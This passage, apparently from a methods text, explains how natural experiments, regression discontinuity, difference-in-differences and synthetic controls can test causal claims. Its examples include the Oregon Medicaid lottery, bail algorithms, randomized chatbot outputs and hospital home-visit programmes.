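This result does not refute the prediction that insurance would improve physical health. About 16% of the lottery's losers had high blood pressure. Coverage lowered this by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, but the interval ran from a fall of 7.2 points, which would be a large improvement, to a rise of 4.5. Medicaid also increased the use of diabetes drugs by 5.4 points. Baicker and colleagues calculated from earlier drug trials that this increase should lower the population's average blood sugar reading by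 0.05 percentage points, far too little for the study to detect. The study did rule out a fall of more than a fifth in the predicted ten-year risk of heart disease.

The results describe people who signed up for the lottery and whose coverage depended on winning it. Compared with everyone in the study, these people were somewhat older, poorer, in worse health and more likely to be white. Hattab, Doherty and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, also found that the effect of winning on insurance uptake varied with age and race. The lottery also could not show what would happen if the state insured everybody, because the winners were a small share of Oregon's uninsured, too few to put much strain on its clinics.

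### Four assumptions and how to check them

To check that a draw was random, researchers usually compare winners and losers on traits recorded before it. The Oregon researchers made 54 such comparisons and found two differences with p-values below 0.05, about what chance would produce. They also reran the state's selection procedure on a computer and got matching results. When one person won, the whole household could apply, so people in larger households were more likely to win. To correct for this, the researchers had to compare households of the same size.

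Even after a fair draw, the comparison can also become biased if winners and losers drop out at different rates. Only half of Oregon's first-year survey sample responded, and the winners' response rate was 1.6 percentage points lower than the losers'. The findings on medical care and debt generally held after a cautious correction for this difference, but the finding that winners rated their own health as better generally did not.

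**The draw changed the action.** This is the easiest assumption to check, because the records show who got a visit. The gap in visits between winners and losers needs to be large as well as real. If winning raised visits by only 2 percentage points, dividing by 0.02 would multiply any flaw in the comparison by 50. In Oregon, the gap in coverage was more than 70 times its standard error.

**The draw affected the outcome only through the action.** Suppose the letter telling patients they had won also gave a helpline number, and the helpline alone cut the winners' return rate by 3.5 points. Visits would then account for only 7 of the 10.5 points, and their true effect would be 10 points, not 15. The division multiplies any such direct effect, and in Oregon it would have multiplied it by four.

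No test can rule out every other way that winning might affect outcomes, but the agency can list whatever else came with winning and measure it. In Oregon, caseworkers also helped some Medicaid applicants apply for other benefits. Finkelstein and colleagues found that winning raised the share of people on food stamps by 1.7 percentage points and the average value of the stamps by about $60 over 16 months, less than 0.5% of annual income. They judged that too small to matter for health or medical care. Self-rated health is harder to interpret. About two-thirds of the later improvement had already appeared in a survey shortly after the draw, before winners had used any more medical care, so people may have been responding to the good news or to the security of being insured. The agency can also compare winners and losers from a district where no nurse was working. Winning could not have got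 them a visit, so it should not have changed their outcomes.

The calculation assumes that no patient would get a visit if they lost the draw but not if they won. This could happen if a patient's doctor would arrange a private nurse after a loss but leave the visit to the agency after a win, and the agency then failed to find the patient. There are probably few such patients in a lottery, but there may be many in a rota.

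### Strict and lenient officials

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are much stricter than others. Researchers have used this to study the effects of prison, pretrial detention and bankruptcy on people whose treatment depended on which judge they drew. These studies, known as leniency designs, rely on the demanding assumption that judges all rank defendants in the same order, even if they draw the line in different places. For bail, this means that if one judge would release a defendant, every judge who is more lenient on average would too (*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, 2025).

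The health agency's rota can give a misleading estimate when Anna and Ben would each visit patients the other would leave out. Anna sends nurses to 60% of patients and Ben to 50%, but only 20% would get a visit from both. Anna would also visit 40% whom Ben would leave out, and each of those visits cuts a patient's risk of return by 10 percentage points. Ben would visit 30% whom Anna would leave out, and each of those visits cuts the risk by 20 points. Anna's extra visits therefore lower her patients' return rate by 4 points, and Ben's lower his by 6. As a result, Anna's patients have a visit rate 10 points higher than Ben's and a return rate 2 points higher. Dividing 2 by 10 suggests that a visit raises the risk of return by 20 points, although every visit in the example lowers it.

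*Leniency Designs* (2025) notes that Imbens and Angrist raised this difficulty in their 1994 paper. Later evidence suggests that it occurs in practice. Differences in skill explain about 40% of the variation in how readily radiologists diagnose a disease. A more skilled radiologist finds cases that a colleague misses and clears patients whom the colleague would have diagnosed, so the two do not rank patients in the same order.

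The first of two main replies is that the assumption can be weaker. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie showed in 2023 that some disagreement does no harm, provided that for each case, the officials who would say yes are more lenient on average than those who would say no. A few odd rankings need not break this condition in a pool of twenty judges, but with only Anna and Ben, every patient whom Ben alone would visit breaks it.

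The other reply comes from courts where several judges decide the same case, so researchers can see them disagree. Sigstad (2026), whose results *Leniency Designs* summarises, found that judges on these panels often break the strict rule, but not badly enough to bias the estimates much. This is less reassuring for jobs in which skill varies as much as it does in radiology, and choosing patients for home visits may be one of them. To find out, the agency could give all its coordinators the same 50 anonymised files and ask whom they would visit. It can also check its existing records, because a coordinator who is more generous overall should be at least as generous with every kind of patient. If Anna visits more patients than Ben overall but fewer of those who live alone, the two rank patients differently.

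Officials may differ in more than leniency. If Anna is better than Ben at booking follow-up appointments, her patients will do better for reasons unrelated to home visits.

### Judging releases that never happened

Differences between judges can also help evaluate an algorithm's choices. In New York City, judges decide whether to jail defendants or release them until trial, and they are supposed to base the decision on how a defendant would behave if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), trained an algorithm to predict that behavior from information available to judges at the hearing. They then asked whether its choices would have been better than the judges'.

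Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The algorithm would release some of them, and those releases are actions that were never taken. Released defendants with similar files may be a poor guide, because judges see things that the files leave out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and a judge releases the 60 whose families have come to court. If 20% of those 60 go on to miss a hearing or commit an offence, the rate among the other 40 might have been different had they been released.

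Lenient judges supply some of the missing outcomes. Take two judges who each see 1,000 comparable defendants, with invented numbers:

| | Released | Of whom failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 140 |
| Lenient judge, after the algorithm jails the 100 it rates riskiest | 800 | 120 |

The last row starts from the 900 people the lenient judge released. All their outcomes are known, and 60 of the 100 people the algorithm picks out failed. Removing those 100 leaves 800 releases, the same number as the strict judge made, with 20 fewer failures than the strict judge had. Some of those 800 are the kind of people the strict judge would have jailed, so the comparison tests releases that the strict judge never made.

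This comparison needs cases to be assigned to the two judges by chance, but it does not need the judges to rank defendants in the same order, because it compares the overall results of two ways of deciding. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* builds on the related point that a new policy, such as a release quota, can be evaluated by considering one judge's decisions at a time. The records cannot show what the 100 people jailed by the lenient judge would have done if released, so an evaluation of a policy that released more people than the most lenient judges do would rest partly on assumptions.

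Kleinberg and colleagues combined several methods, including comparisons based on the near-random assignment of judges. In one simulation, following the algorithm would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. Judges may have aims besides preventing crime in general, so the researchers also looked at other outcomes. They found that violent crime fell too, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

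Later work makes fewer assumptions. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data with a method developed by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method allows for judges having their own priorities and knowing things about a case that the data omit. Judges count as mistaken only if no combination of priorities and accurate predictions could explain their decisions. Even so, Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. This finding is more modest than a 24.7% cut in crime, and I would put more weight on it.

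In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that strictness alone would not raise or lower a judge's score. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The agency could run the same comparison on coordinators who don't follow the concept's advice.

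### Algorithms that choose at random

Many AI systems now routinely make random choices. A chatbot given the same question twice will usually write two different answers, and which one a person sees is partly chance. Athey and colleagues call each such interaction a micro experiment, an experiment with a single participant. In their example, a language model writes two pitches asking someone to support a loan, both tailored to that person, and sends one at random. An analyst wants to know whether concrete pitches work better than vague ones.

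Comparing everyone who saw a concrete pitch with everyone who saw a vague one would not answer this, because the model may write concrete pitches for people who were already inclined to say yes. The solution is to keep a record of the pitch that was not sent. The analyst sets aside every pair in which both pitches were concrete or both were vague. In the remaining pairs a coin decided which kind the person saw, so the effect is

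E[Y | concrete sent, vague held back] − E[Y | vague sent, concrete held back],

where Y is 1 if the person supports the loan. This works even if the model tailored its pitches to a trait that nobody recorded, because that trait influenced which two pitches were written and not which of them was sent. Adjusting for recorded traits, as in off-policy evaluation, would not remove that bias.

If the two pitches were not equally likely to be sent, the analyst needs their probabilities, which few systems store. The analyst can sometimes estimate them by rerunning the system on the same request until it has produced r pitches of the kind the person saw. If that takes T runs, T/r will on average equal 1 divided by the probability, which is the weight required. The reruns must use the same version of the system with the same settings, which may be impossible if the company has retired the model. As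 a check, among requests where 70% of the reruns produce a concrete pitch, about 70% of the original recipients should have seen one.

### What chance actually varied

A concrete pitch may also tell more of a story or make the reader feel guiltier, so the comparison measures the combined effect of concreteness and whatever tends to accompany it in the model's pitches. This can help a company decide which of its existing pitches to send, but it does not test the concept that concreteness itself is persuasive. If every concrete pitch appealed to guilt and no vague one did, no amount of data from that system could separate the two effects.

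The other natural experiments have the same weakness:

| Source of chance | What it varied | What a concept might be about |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's lottery | The right to apply for Medicaid | Regular treatment for high blood pressure |
| A rota of judges | Detention in borderline cases, plus anything else that strict judges do differently | Detention of people who are clearly dangerous |
| A random choice of pitch | A whole text | Concreteness |
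| A lottery for home support | A package of visits, medicine checks and a helpline | A nurse's visit within five days |

People hold lotteries for things they already hand out, in their existing form, and among people who have asked for them. Officials assigned by rota mostly disagree about borderline cases. An AI-taught concept is most valuable when it draws a distinction that nobody had made before, and an institution is unlikely to have left such a distinction to chance. In the chess puzzle described earlier, a lottery between "bishop to e3" and "some other plan" would not have tested the important part of the plan, the detour through g5.

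Comparing two lotteries can sometimes reveal an effect that neither could show alone. If the full home support package cut returns by 15 points in one lottery, and medicine checks and the helpline alone cut them by 6 in an earlier one, visits may account for the other 9. But this assumes that the two lotteries reached similar patients and that visits work equally well with and without the rest of the package. The agency will probably have to hold its own lottery to test whether a visit within five days does more than one in the third week.

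## Using cut-offs and changes that reached some places first

Institutions seldom assign services by lottery, but they often ration them by a score or introduce them in a few places first. An agency might send nurses only to patients above a certain level of risk, or start home visits in some districts a year before others. Researchers use the term "quasi-experiments" for comparisons based on these cut-offs and staggered starts. Because the service wasn't assigned at random, these comparisons need stronger assumptions than a lottery does.

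### Comparing patients on either side of a line

Suppose a hospital gives every patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and nurses visit everyone who scores 60 or more. Among patients just below the line, 27% return to hospital. Among those just above it, 16% do. A patient who scores 59 is hardly different from one who scores 60, so the 11-point drop is probably the effect of the visits. This method is called regression discontinuity. With S for the score,

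effect at the line = lim(s↓60) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑60) E[Y | S = s] = 16% − 27% = −11 points,

where the arrows mean that the score approaches 60 from above and from below.

Reweighting would be useless here because the scores of patients who got a visit don't overlap with the scores of those who didn't. For example, every patient scoring 70 got a visit, and no patient scoring 50 did. Regression discontinuity relies instead on the assumption that the return rates with and without visits would both change smoothly as the score passes 60.

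Few patients score almost exactly 60, so the agency has to include others whose risks differ more. Suppose each extra point on the score adds 0.4 percentage points to the return rate, with or without a visit. Then 25% of patients scoring between 50 and 60 will return, and 18% of those scoring between 60 and 70. The gap is only 7 percentage points because the visited patients were sicker. To correct for this, analysts fit a sloping line to the results on each side and compare the two lines at 60, which again gives a gap of 11 percentage points.

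The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 500 patients on each side, the gap between the plain averages has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the scores are evenly spread, the gap between the fitted lines at 60 has a standard error twice as large, so the range within two standard errors is about 1 to 21 points. A narrower band would make the slope matter less but leave fewer patients.

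### What can go wrong at the line

The comparison fails if anything else changes at 60. If the hospital also arranges meal deliveries for patients who score 60 or more, the drop measures the combined effect of visits and meals. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of studies that look for a jump in deaths at 21, the legal drinking age in the United States. Researchers can attribute the jump to drinking only if deaths would not have jumped at 21 for some other reason, which is hard to check. The agency should at least find out what else its staff use the score for.

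It also fails if staff adjust scores to get visits for particular patients. Suppose 100 patients fall just below the line and 100 just above it, visits do nothing, and 20% of each group would return to hospital. Staff are worried about 20 of the patients below the line, half of whom will return, and raise their scores above it. That leaves 80 patients below the line with 10 returns (12.5%) and 120 above it with 30 returns (25%), so visits appear to double the risk.

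The uneven numbers reveal the problem, because assigning 200 patients by fair coin toss would produce a split at least as uneven as 120 to 80 less than 1% of the time. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes this coin-toss test and a more general one that looks for a sudden change in the number of patients at each score. But suppose staff also free up visits by lowering the scores of 20 robust patients above the line, none of whom will return. There are now 100 patients on each side, with return rates of 10% and 30%, so the comparison is worse than before even though the numbers are equal. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) shows that testing the numbers works only if the manipulation runs in one direction.

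Staff can also check whether traits recorded earlier, such as age or past admissions, jump at the cut-off. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) warns against treating the lack of a significant jump as proof that the groups are alike, since a real one can easily go undetected in a small sample. It suggests assuming that the groups differ unless the data show otherwise.

*Regression Discontinuity Designs* points out that the same check works for later events that a visit could not affect. Running dozens of these comparisons is unwise. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* gives more weight to testing whether the number of cases jumps at the cut-off. *A First Course in Causal Inference* credits this test to McCrary, and *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* applies it to real data.

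Stanford Hospital's AI risk score illustrates these checks. When a patient's score reached 65, her nurse and doctor received an alert to meet and look for reasons she might be getting worse. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, estimated that the combined rate of emergency-team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests fell by 10.4 percentage points at that cut-off (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). They found no bunching of scores, no jump in age or previous illness, and no significant drop in these events at 65 before the alerts began.

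The result is still fragile. It came from 963 patients within 7 points of the cut-off, and the interval included zero when the researchers used bands wider than 9 points. They also sorted patients by their highest score during the stay. An alert could have lowered that score by prompting earlier treatment, although they saw no sign of this. The estimate covers the combined effect of the score, alert and meeting, so it can't show how much the score itself contributed.

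### How far from the line the result holds

The 11-point drop applies to patients who score about 60. A patient who scores 90 may be too ill for a visit to help, and a patient who scores 20 may not need one.

Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital operator, has evidence from several levels of risk. In 2016 and 2017, its 21 hospitals in Northern California began follow-up calls to discharged patients whose predicted risk of readmission or death was at least 25%. Marafino, Escobar and colleagues found that readmissions were 2.7 percentage points lower just above that cut-off than just below it (*Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*, 2021). At a second cut-off of 45%, the drop was only 1.2 points and was not statistically significant.

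Patients on both sides of the 45% line were already in the programme. Those above it were supposed to get more intensive calls, but enrolled patients averaged 5.8 contacts above the line and 5.6 below it. The comparison at that line is therefore between two nearly identical services, so it can't show whether the programme did less for high-risk patients. A separate before-and-after comparison among high-risk patients is more relevant. It found no significant reduction, but its confidence interval included the benefit found for the programme as a whole, so it can't establish a difference either.

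Kaiser later ran a trial among patients below the 25% line. Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) randomised 9,959 of them at 19 hospitals, and 7.7% of those offered the programme were readmitted, compared with 8.2% of the others. The half-point difference has a standard error of about half a point, so it could easily be chance, but a benefit of 2.7 points among these patients is very unlikely. Anyone who assumed the drop at the line applied to everyone would have greatly overestimated the programme's benefit for low-risk patients.

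### Comparing changes between districts

Suppose some districts begin home visits this year and others do not. The return rates for fragile patients are:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts that began visits | 32% | 15% | −17 points |
| Other districts | 28% | 26% | −2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −15 points |

From the before-and-after comparison alone, we would estimate that visits reduced returns by 17 points. But returns also fell by 2 points where there were no visits, so the estimated reduction is 15 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

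The two groups need not start at the same level. They do need to have parallel trends, which means that without visits, their average return rates would have changed by the same amount:

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | began] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | did not begin].

Under this assumption, the first group would have gone from 32% to 30% without visits. If it was already improving by 3 points a year more than the other group, it would have reached 27% without them, and the true effect is 12 points. Managers who volunteer for a new scheme may well be improving other things too, or they may have volunteered after an unusually bad year, in which case some of the fall would be regression to the mean.

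Trends that are parallel in percentage points will usually not be parallel in proportional terms. Suppose returns in the other districts had halved, from 28% to 14%. Without visits, the first group's rate would have fallen from 32% to 18% if it dropped by the same 14 points, or to 16% if it also halved. If the rate with visits was 15%, the visits lowered it by 3 points under the first assumption and 1 point under the second. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2023) shows that the choice of scale stops mattering essentially only when the population divides into people whose treatment was as good as random and people whose untreated outcomes would not have changed over time.

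The number of districts matters as well as the number of patients. A flu outbreak or a closed ward can raise returns across a whole district. With only one district in each group, such an event would look like an effect of visits, even if the agency had records for a million patients. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* that two American states are enough for the calculation, but it takes many to average out local events.

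### Checking earlier years

Staff can check whether the gap between the groups was already changing before visits began. Researchers usually estimate the change for each earlier year and consider the check passed if no estimate is statistically significant.

Passing this check is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), Roth examined 12 economics papers that used it. For each, he calculated how fast the groups would have to drift apart, at a steady rate, for the check to detect the drift half the time. In the most extreme case, that drift would bias the result by more than the estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only 24% of the time.

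In the simplest case, there is one earlier year and one later year, both measured equally precisely. A steady drift shifts both estimates by the same amount. A drift large enough to fail the check half the time will therefore make an action that has no effect look significantly helpful or harmful just as often.

Analysing only the cases that pass can make the bias worse, because both estimates use the year just before visits began as their baseline. Suppose visits do nothing and the first group improves by 3 points a year more than the other. If chance makes the first group's return rate look 2 points too high in the baseline year, its extra improvement appears to be only 1 point before visits began and 5 points afterwards. This makes the agency more likely to pass the check and also makes the false benefit larger. In Roth's calculations, this kind of selection increased the bias by up to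 48% for the average effect and up to 103% for the first year's effect.

Recent simulations gave similar results. In *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a check using 1,000 units detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63% of the time. When the true effect was zero but the groups were drifting apart, studies that passed the check still produced too many false positives.

Abadie and colleagues still recommend checking, because it catches at least some bad comparisons and they expect that benefit to outweigh the distortion. The agency should also report how large a drift its check could have missed. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog favours using many earlier years, so that a difference in trends has more time to emerge. More years help less if the groups differ because of something recent. In a study of COVID-19 cases, for instance, parallel trends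 before 2019 would be almost meaningless.

Even a perfect record of parallel trends cannot rule out a new difference that arises when visits begin. Roth gives the example of a state that raises its minimum wage and reforms unemployment insurance at the same time.

### Allowing the trends to differ

Instead of assuming that trends are exactly parallel, the agency can work out how far they would have to diverge to change its conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, use the differences before an action to limit the possible differences afterwards. Suppose the gap between the districts never changed by more than 3 points in any earlier year. The effect of visits in the first year, before allowing for chance, would be:

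| Largest divergence allowed in the first year | Effect of visits |
|---|---|
| None | 15-point fall |
| 3 points, the earlier maximum | 12- to 18-point fall |
| 6 points, twice the maximum | 9- to 21-point fall |
| 15 points, five times the maximum | 0- to 30-point fall |

The divergence would have to be five times as large as any seen before to account for the whole benefit, but only a little over three times as large to bring the effect below the 5 points that justify the nurses' time. The ranges widen in later years because divergences can add up.

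These limits are useful only if the past is a reasonable guide to what would have happened next. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, propose setting a maximum acceptable difference between the earlier trends in advance, and giving no estimate of the effect if the difference exceeds it. Otherwise, the method widens the confidence interval to allow for the remaining difference, and the interval stays valid after the check. They applied this to a pilot scheme in Vietnam that abolished district councils in some provinces. Trends in education and cultural programmes were almost parallel and trends in tap water differed slightly, and for both the interval included zero. Trends in agricultural advice centres differed so much that the method gave no estimate.

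Another option is to project the earlier trend forward, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) does. Suppose the gap between the two groups of districts narrowed from 7 points to 6, then to 4, before visits began. If the gap would have stayed at 4 without visits, the effect is 15 points. If it would have narrowed by another 2 points, the effect is 13. If the narrowing would have kept accelerating, to 3 points, the effect is 12. We can't tell from the earlier years whether the narrowing would have kept accelerating, even though a curve fits those years perfectly well.

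The baseline may be wrong if districts change their behaviour before the official start. If nurses made trial visits the year before, and these cut the return rate from 34% to 32%, the estimated effect would be 2 points too small. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) shows how to allow for early reactions and diverging trends together.

### When districts start at different times

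Districts often start home visits at different times. The usual regression, with a term for each district, a term for each year and a single effect of visits, can then give a badly misleading answer. An example from Abadie and colleagues applies equally well to home visits. Suppose visits prevent 1 return per 100 patients in their first year and 4 in their second, because nurses gain experience, and nothing else changes.

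| Returns prevented per 100 patients | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A, which starts in year 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| District B, which starts in year 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between years 1 and 2, A improves by 1 and B does not change, so the estimated benefit is 1. Between years 2 and 3, B starts visits, and the regression uses A as the comparison because A's visits continue. B improves by 1 and A by 3, so the estimated benefit is −2. The regression averages the two estimates to get −0.5. Visits therefore appear to cause an extra 0.5 returns per 100 patients, even though they prevented returns in every district and year that had them.

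The remedy is to use only districts without visits as comparisons. One method, by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, estimates the district and year terms from unvisited patients only, predicts what would have happened without visits, and subtracts the prediction from the actual result. In the example, it gives the correct effect for year 2 but cannot estimate one for year 3, because every district has visits by then. The agency could keep a comparison group for longer by delaying visits in the last few districts. Analysts must also decide whether to compare against districts that never start or those that have not started yet. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) notes that each choice needs its own version of the parallel trends assumption.

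The regression is sometimes more accurate. Abadie and colleagues studied American states that began allowing one spouse to divorce without the other's consent. The single-effect regression estimated a fall of 0.22 divorces per 1,000 people a year, close to the average fall of 0.28 from a method that estimated each year's effect separately. It probably helped that many states in the data had never changed their law. But the single figure did not show that there was a rise of about 0.3 in the first seven years, followed by a long-run fall of about 0.4. An agency that wants to know whether visits keep working should estimate each year's effect separately.

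### New Jersey's minimum wage

The best-known use of difference-in-differences tested a prediction of the standard competitive model in economics that employers hire fewer people when a law raises the minimum wage. On 1 April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not change its own. Under that model, New Jersey should have ended up with fewer jobs than if it had kept its minimum at $4.25.

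Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, ran two surveys of 410 fast-food restaurants, one shortly before the increase and one some months after it. Some of the restaurants were in New Jersey and the rest were in eastern Pennsylvania. Starting wages in New Jersey went up by 10%, so the law had clearly changed what employers paid. Average employment, counted in full-time equivalents, moved as follows:

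| Workers per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.2 |

The average New Jersey restaurant therefore gained about 2.8 workers, or 13%, relative to the average Pennsylvania restaurant, although the theory had predicted a loss. Most of that relative gain came from the fall in employment in Pennsylvania. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether employment in New Jersey would have fallen as much without the new law.

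Card and Krueger also compared restaurants within New Jersey. Some already paid more than $5.00, so the law hardly affected them. Employment in these restaurants changed by about the same amount as in Pennsylvania, while restaurants that had to raise wages took on more staff. This makes it less likely that something peculiar to Pennsylvania explains the result.

Neumark and Wascher, in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, challenged the survey data. For comparable groups of restaurants, the survey implied a 17.6% relative rise in New Jersey's employment, but payroll records implied a 4.6% fall. Both sides compared the same two states, so a failure of parallel trends does not explain the difference.

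Card and Krueger (1998) replied with *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, which used more representative payroll data and found similar or slightly faster employment growth in New Jersey. They also found that trends in their critics' sample varied sharply with whether a firm reported its payroll weekly, fortnightly or monthly, possibly for seasonal reasons. Once they allowed for this, hours worked grew equally in the two states.

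The later data support neither the 13% rise in employment nor a large loss of jobs. They can't exclude a small loss, which would fit the theory because it predicted a loss without saying how large. With only two states, a local slump in Pennsylvania could also have hidden a loss. If economists had written down beforehand how many jobs they expected the higher minimum wage to eliminate, the study could have tested their prediction much more severely.

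### Testing the concept as well as the visits

As in a trial, an overall result cannot distinguish the concept from rival explanations. If 11 of every 15 patients near the cut-off are fragile, the concept predicts an 11-point drop in risk there. The same drop would occur if visits cut everyone's risk by 11 points.

The agency therefore has to estimate the drop separately for fragile patients and others. *Leveraging Covariates in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) stresses that the trait used to divide them must be one the action cannot have affected, which is another reason to label patients from their discharge records. The score that decides visits should also differ from the concept. If nurses visit everyone the concept marks as fragile and nobody else, there are no unvisited fragile patients near the line and no visited patients who are not fragile.

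Separate estimates need many patients. The concept predicts a difference of 15 points between the two drops, but with 500 patients on each side of the line, half of them fragile, the estimate of that difference has a standard error of about 10 points. In one set of simulations in *Testing for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026), a test for differing effects detected them in about 3% of samples of 500, 27% of samples of 1,000 and 77% of samples of 2,000.

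District records can usually supply more patients, because the comparison is not limited to those near a line. Suppose the first districts offered visits to all discharged patients:

| Patients | Districts with visits | Other districts | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 32% → 15% | 28% → 26% | −15 points |
| Others, if the concept is right | 12% → 10% | 11% → 9% | none |
| Others, if visits halve everyone's risk | 12% → 5% | 11% → 9% | −5 points |

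The last two rows distinguish the concept from its closest rival. But if nurses visited only fragile patients, we could not learn how visits affect the other patients. Data on those patients could still help us check for parallel trends. If their returns fell by 5 points more in the districts with visits, something else was probably improving there, and the effect on fragile patients might be 10 points instead of 15.

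The agency can't use the same patients both to measure background change and to test the concept's claim that visits do nothing for them. Where nurses visited everyone, subtracting the other patients' 5-point improvement as background change would assume that the claim is true.

A real difference between the groups may also have a cause that the concept leaves out. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) distinguishes a difference in effects between two groups from a difference caused by belonging to one of them. Perhaps visits help people who live alone, and most fragile patients in these districts live alone. The agency could still use the concept to choose the right patients here, but not in a town where most fragile patients live with their families. To check, the agency can compare the effect of visits on fragile and other patients who live alone, then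 do the same for patients who live with others.

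## Comparing one-off decisions with similar historical cases

A health agency may send nurses to thousands of patients, but it will merge its two hospitals only once. Signing a peace treaty or abolishing a tax is also a one-off decision. Nobody can randomise a single case, so evidence about the option not taken has to come from places and times where somebody chose differently.

Suppose an AI system has taught the agency's planners to recognise "twinned" hospitals, which share so many surgeons that neither can plan its operations without the other. The concept predicts that merging twinned hospitals shortens the average wait for a planned operation by three weeks within two years, and that merging other hospitals makes no difference. The agency merges a twinned pair, and two years later the average wait has fallen from 21 weeks to 17. The concept predicted 17 weeks with the merger and 20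 without it, but the 20-week prediction remains untested because the merger went ahead.

### The most similar case

The planners could look for a region much like theirs that kept its twinned hospitals separate. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called this kind of comparison the method of difference in *A System of Logic*. If circumstances A, B and C lead to results a, b and c, while B and C alone lead only to b and c, then A must have played a part in causing a.

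Political scientists call their version the most-similar-cases design. The planners list everything apart from a merger that affects waits, such as the number of surgeons and the age of the population. They then find the unmerged region that comes closest on the whole list and compare its wait with their own. Write i for the merged region and j for the other, with Y(1) and Y(0) for the wait with and without a merger. The comparison gives

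Yᵢ(1) − Yⱼ(0) = [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] + [Yᵢ(0) − Yⱼ(0)].

The first bracket is the effect of the merger. The second is the difference there would have been between the regions if neither had merged its hospitals, which the planners have to assume is zero. If the closest region has a wait of 18 weeks, the merger appears to have saved one week. But if that region's wait would have been two weeks shorter than the planners' own without any merger, the merger saved three weeks.

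Mill doubted that anyone could satisfy this assumption for whole societies. Comparing two nations alike in everything except their tariffs would prove which policy makes a country richer, but Mill called the idea of finding such a pair "manifestly absurd". Nations alike in everything else would have chosen the same tariffs. Likewise, the other region had some reason for keeping its hospitals separate, and that reason may also affect its waiting times.

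Comparing a handful of cases cannot rule out a hidden difference between them. Suppose half of all regions have an unrecorded trait that adds six weeks to the wait. Two regions picked without regard to the trait have an even chance of differing on it, and that difference would be twice the size of a three-week effect. If a lottery told 100 regions to merge their hospitals and another 100 not to, the trait would typically shift the comparison by only 0.4 weeks. As Seawright explains, random assignment balances the differences between cases only on average, so two regions may still differ greatly. Careful matching is also limited. If ten independent traits matter and half of all regions have each one, only about one pair of regions in a thousand will match on all ten.

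The method of difference also assumes that a cause always produces its effect. Sekhon argues that this assumption leads to serious errors. The sociologist Theda Skocpol linked foreign threats to social revolutions, and Barbara Geddes disputed the link using her own data. Sekhon finds Geddes's criticism valid if Skocpol meant that the link is deterministic, but Geddes's data support Skocpol if she meant only that threats make revolution more likely.

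Chance also limits how much one well-matched pair can show. Suppose waits fall in 80% of twinned regions that merge their hospitals and in 40% of those that do not. Waits will then fall only in the merged region in 48% of matched pairs (0.8 × 0.6). If mergers made no difference and waits fell in 60% of all regions, the same pattern would appear in 24% of pairs (0.6 × 0.4). A pair that fits the concept perfectly therefore only doubles the odds in the concept's favour.

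Looking for what successful mergers have in common is an even weaker method. Mill pointed out that a circumstance shared by two great philosophers need not explain their greatness, because greatness can have many causes. Even if every successful merger on a list involved twinned hospitals, every failed merger left off the list might have involved them too.

### Building a comparison from several cases

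A mixture of several regions may match the merged region better than any one of them alone. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller explain how to calculate the best mixture. The method grew out of an earlier study that combined two Spanish regions to estimate how the Basque Country's economy would have grown without terrorism.

The agency would proceed in four steps:

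1. List the regions that could serve as comparisons, leaving out any that merged their own hospitals. Statisticians call this list the donor pool.
2. Give each region j a weight wⱼ. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to one.
3. Choose the weights that best reproduce the merged region's past, by minimising Σₖ vₖ(X₁ₖ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₖ)². Here X₁ₖ is the merged region's value on item k, such as its wait in a given earlier year or its number of surgeons, Xⱼₖ is region j's value, and vₖ is the importance of that item for predicting waits.
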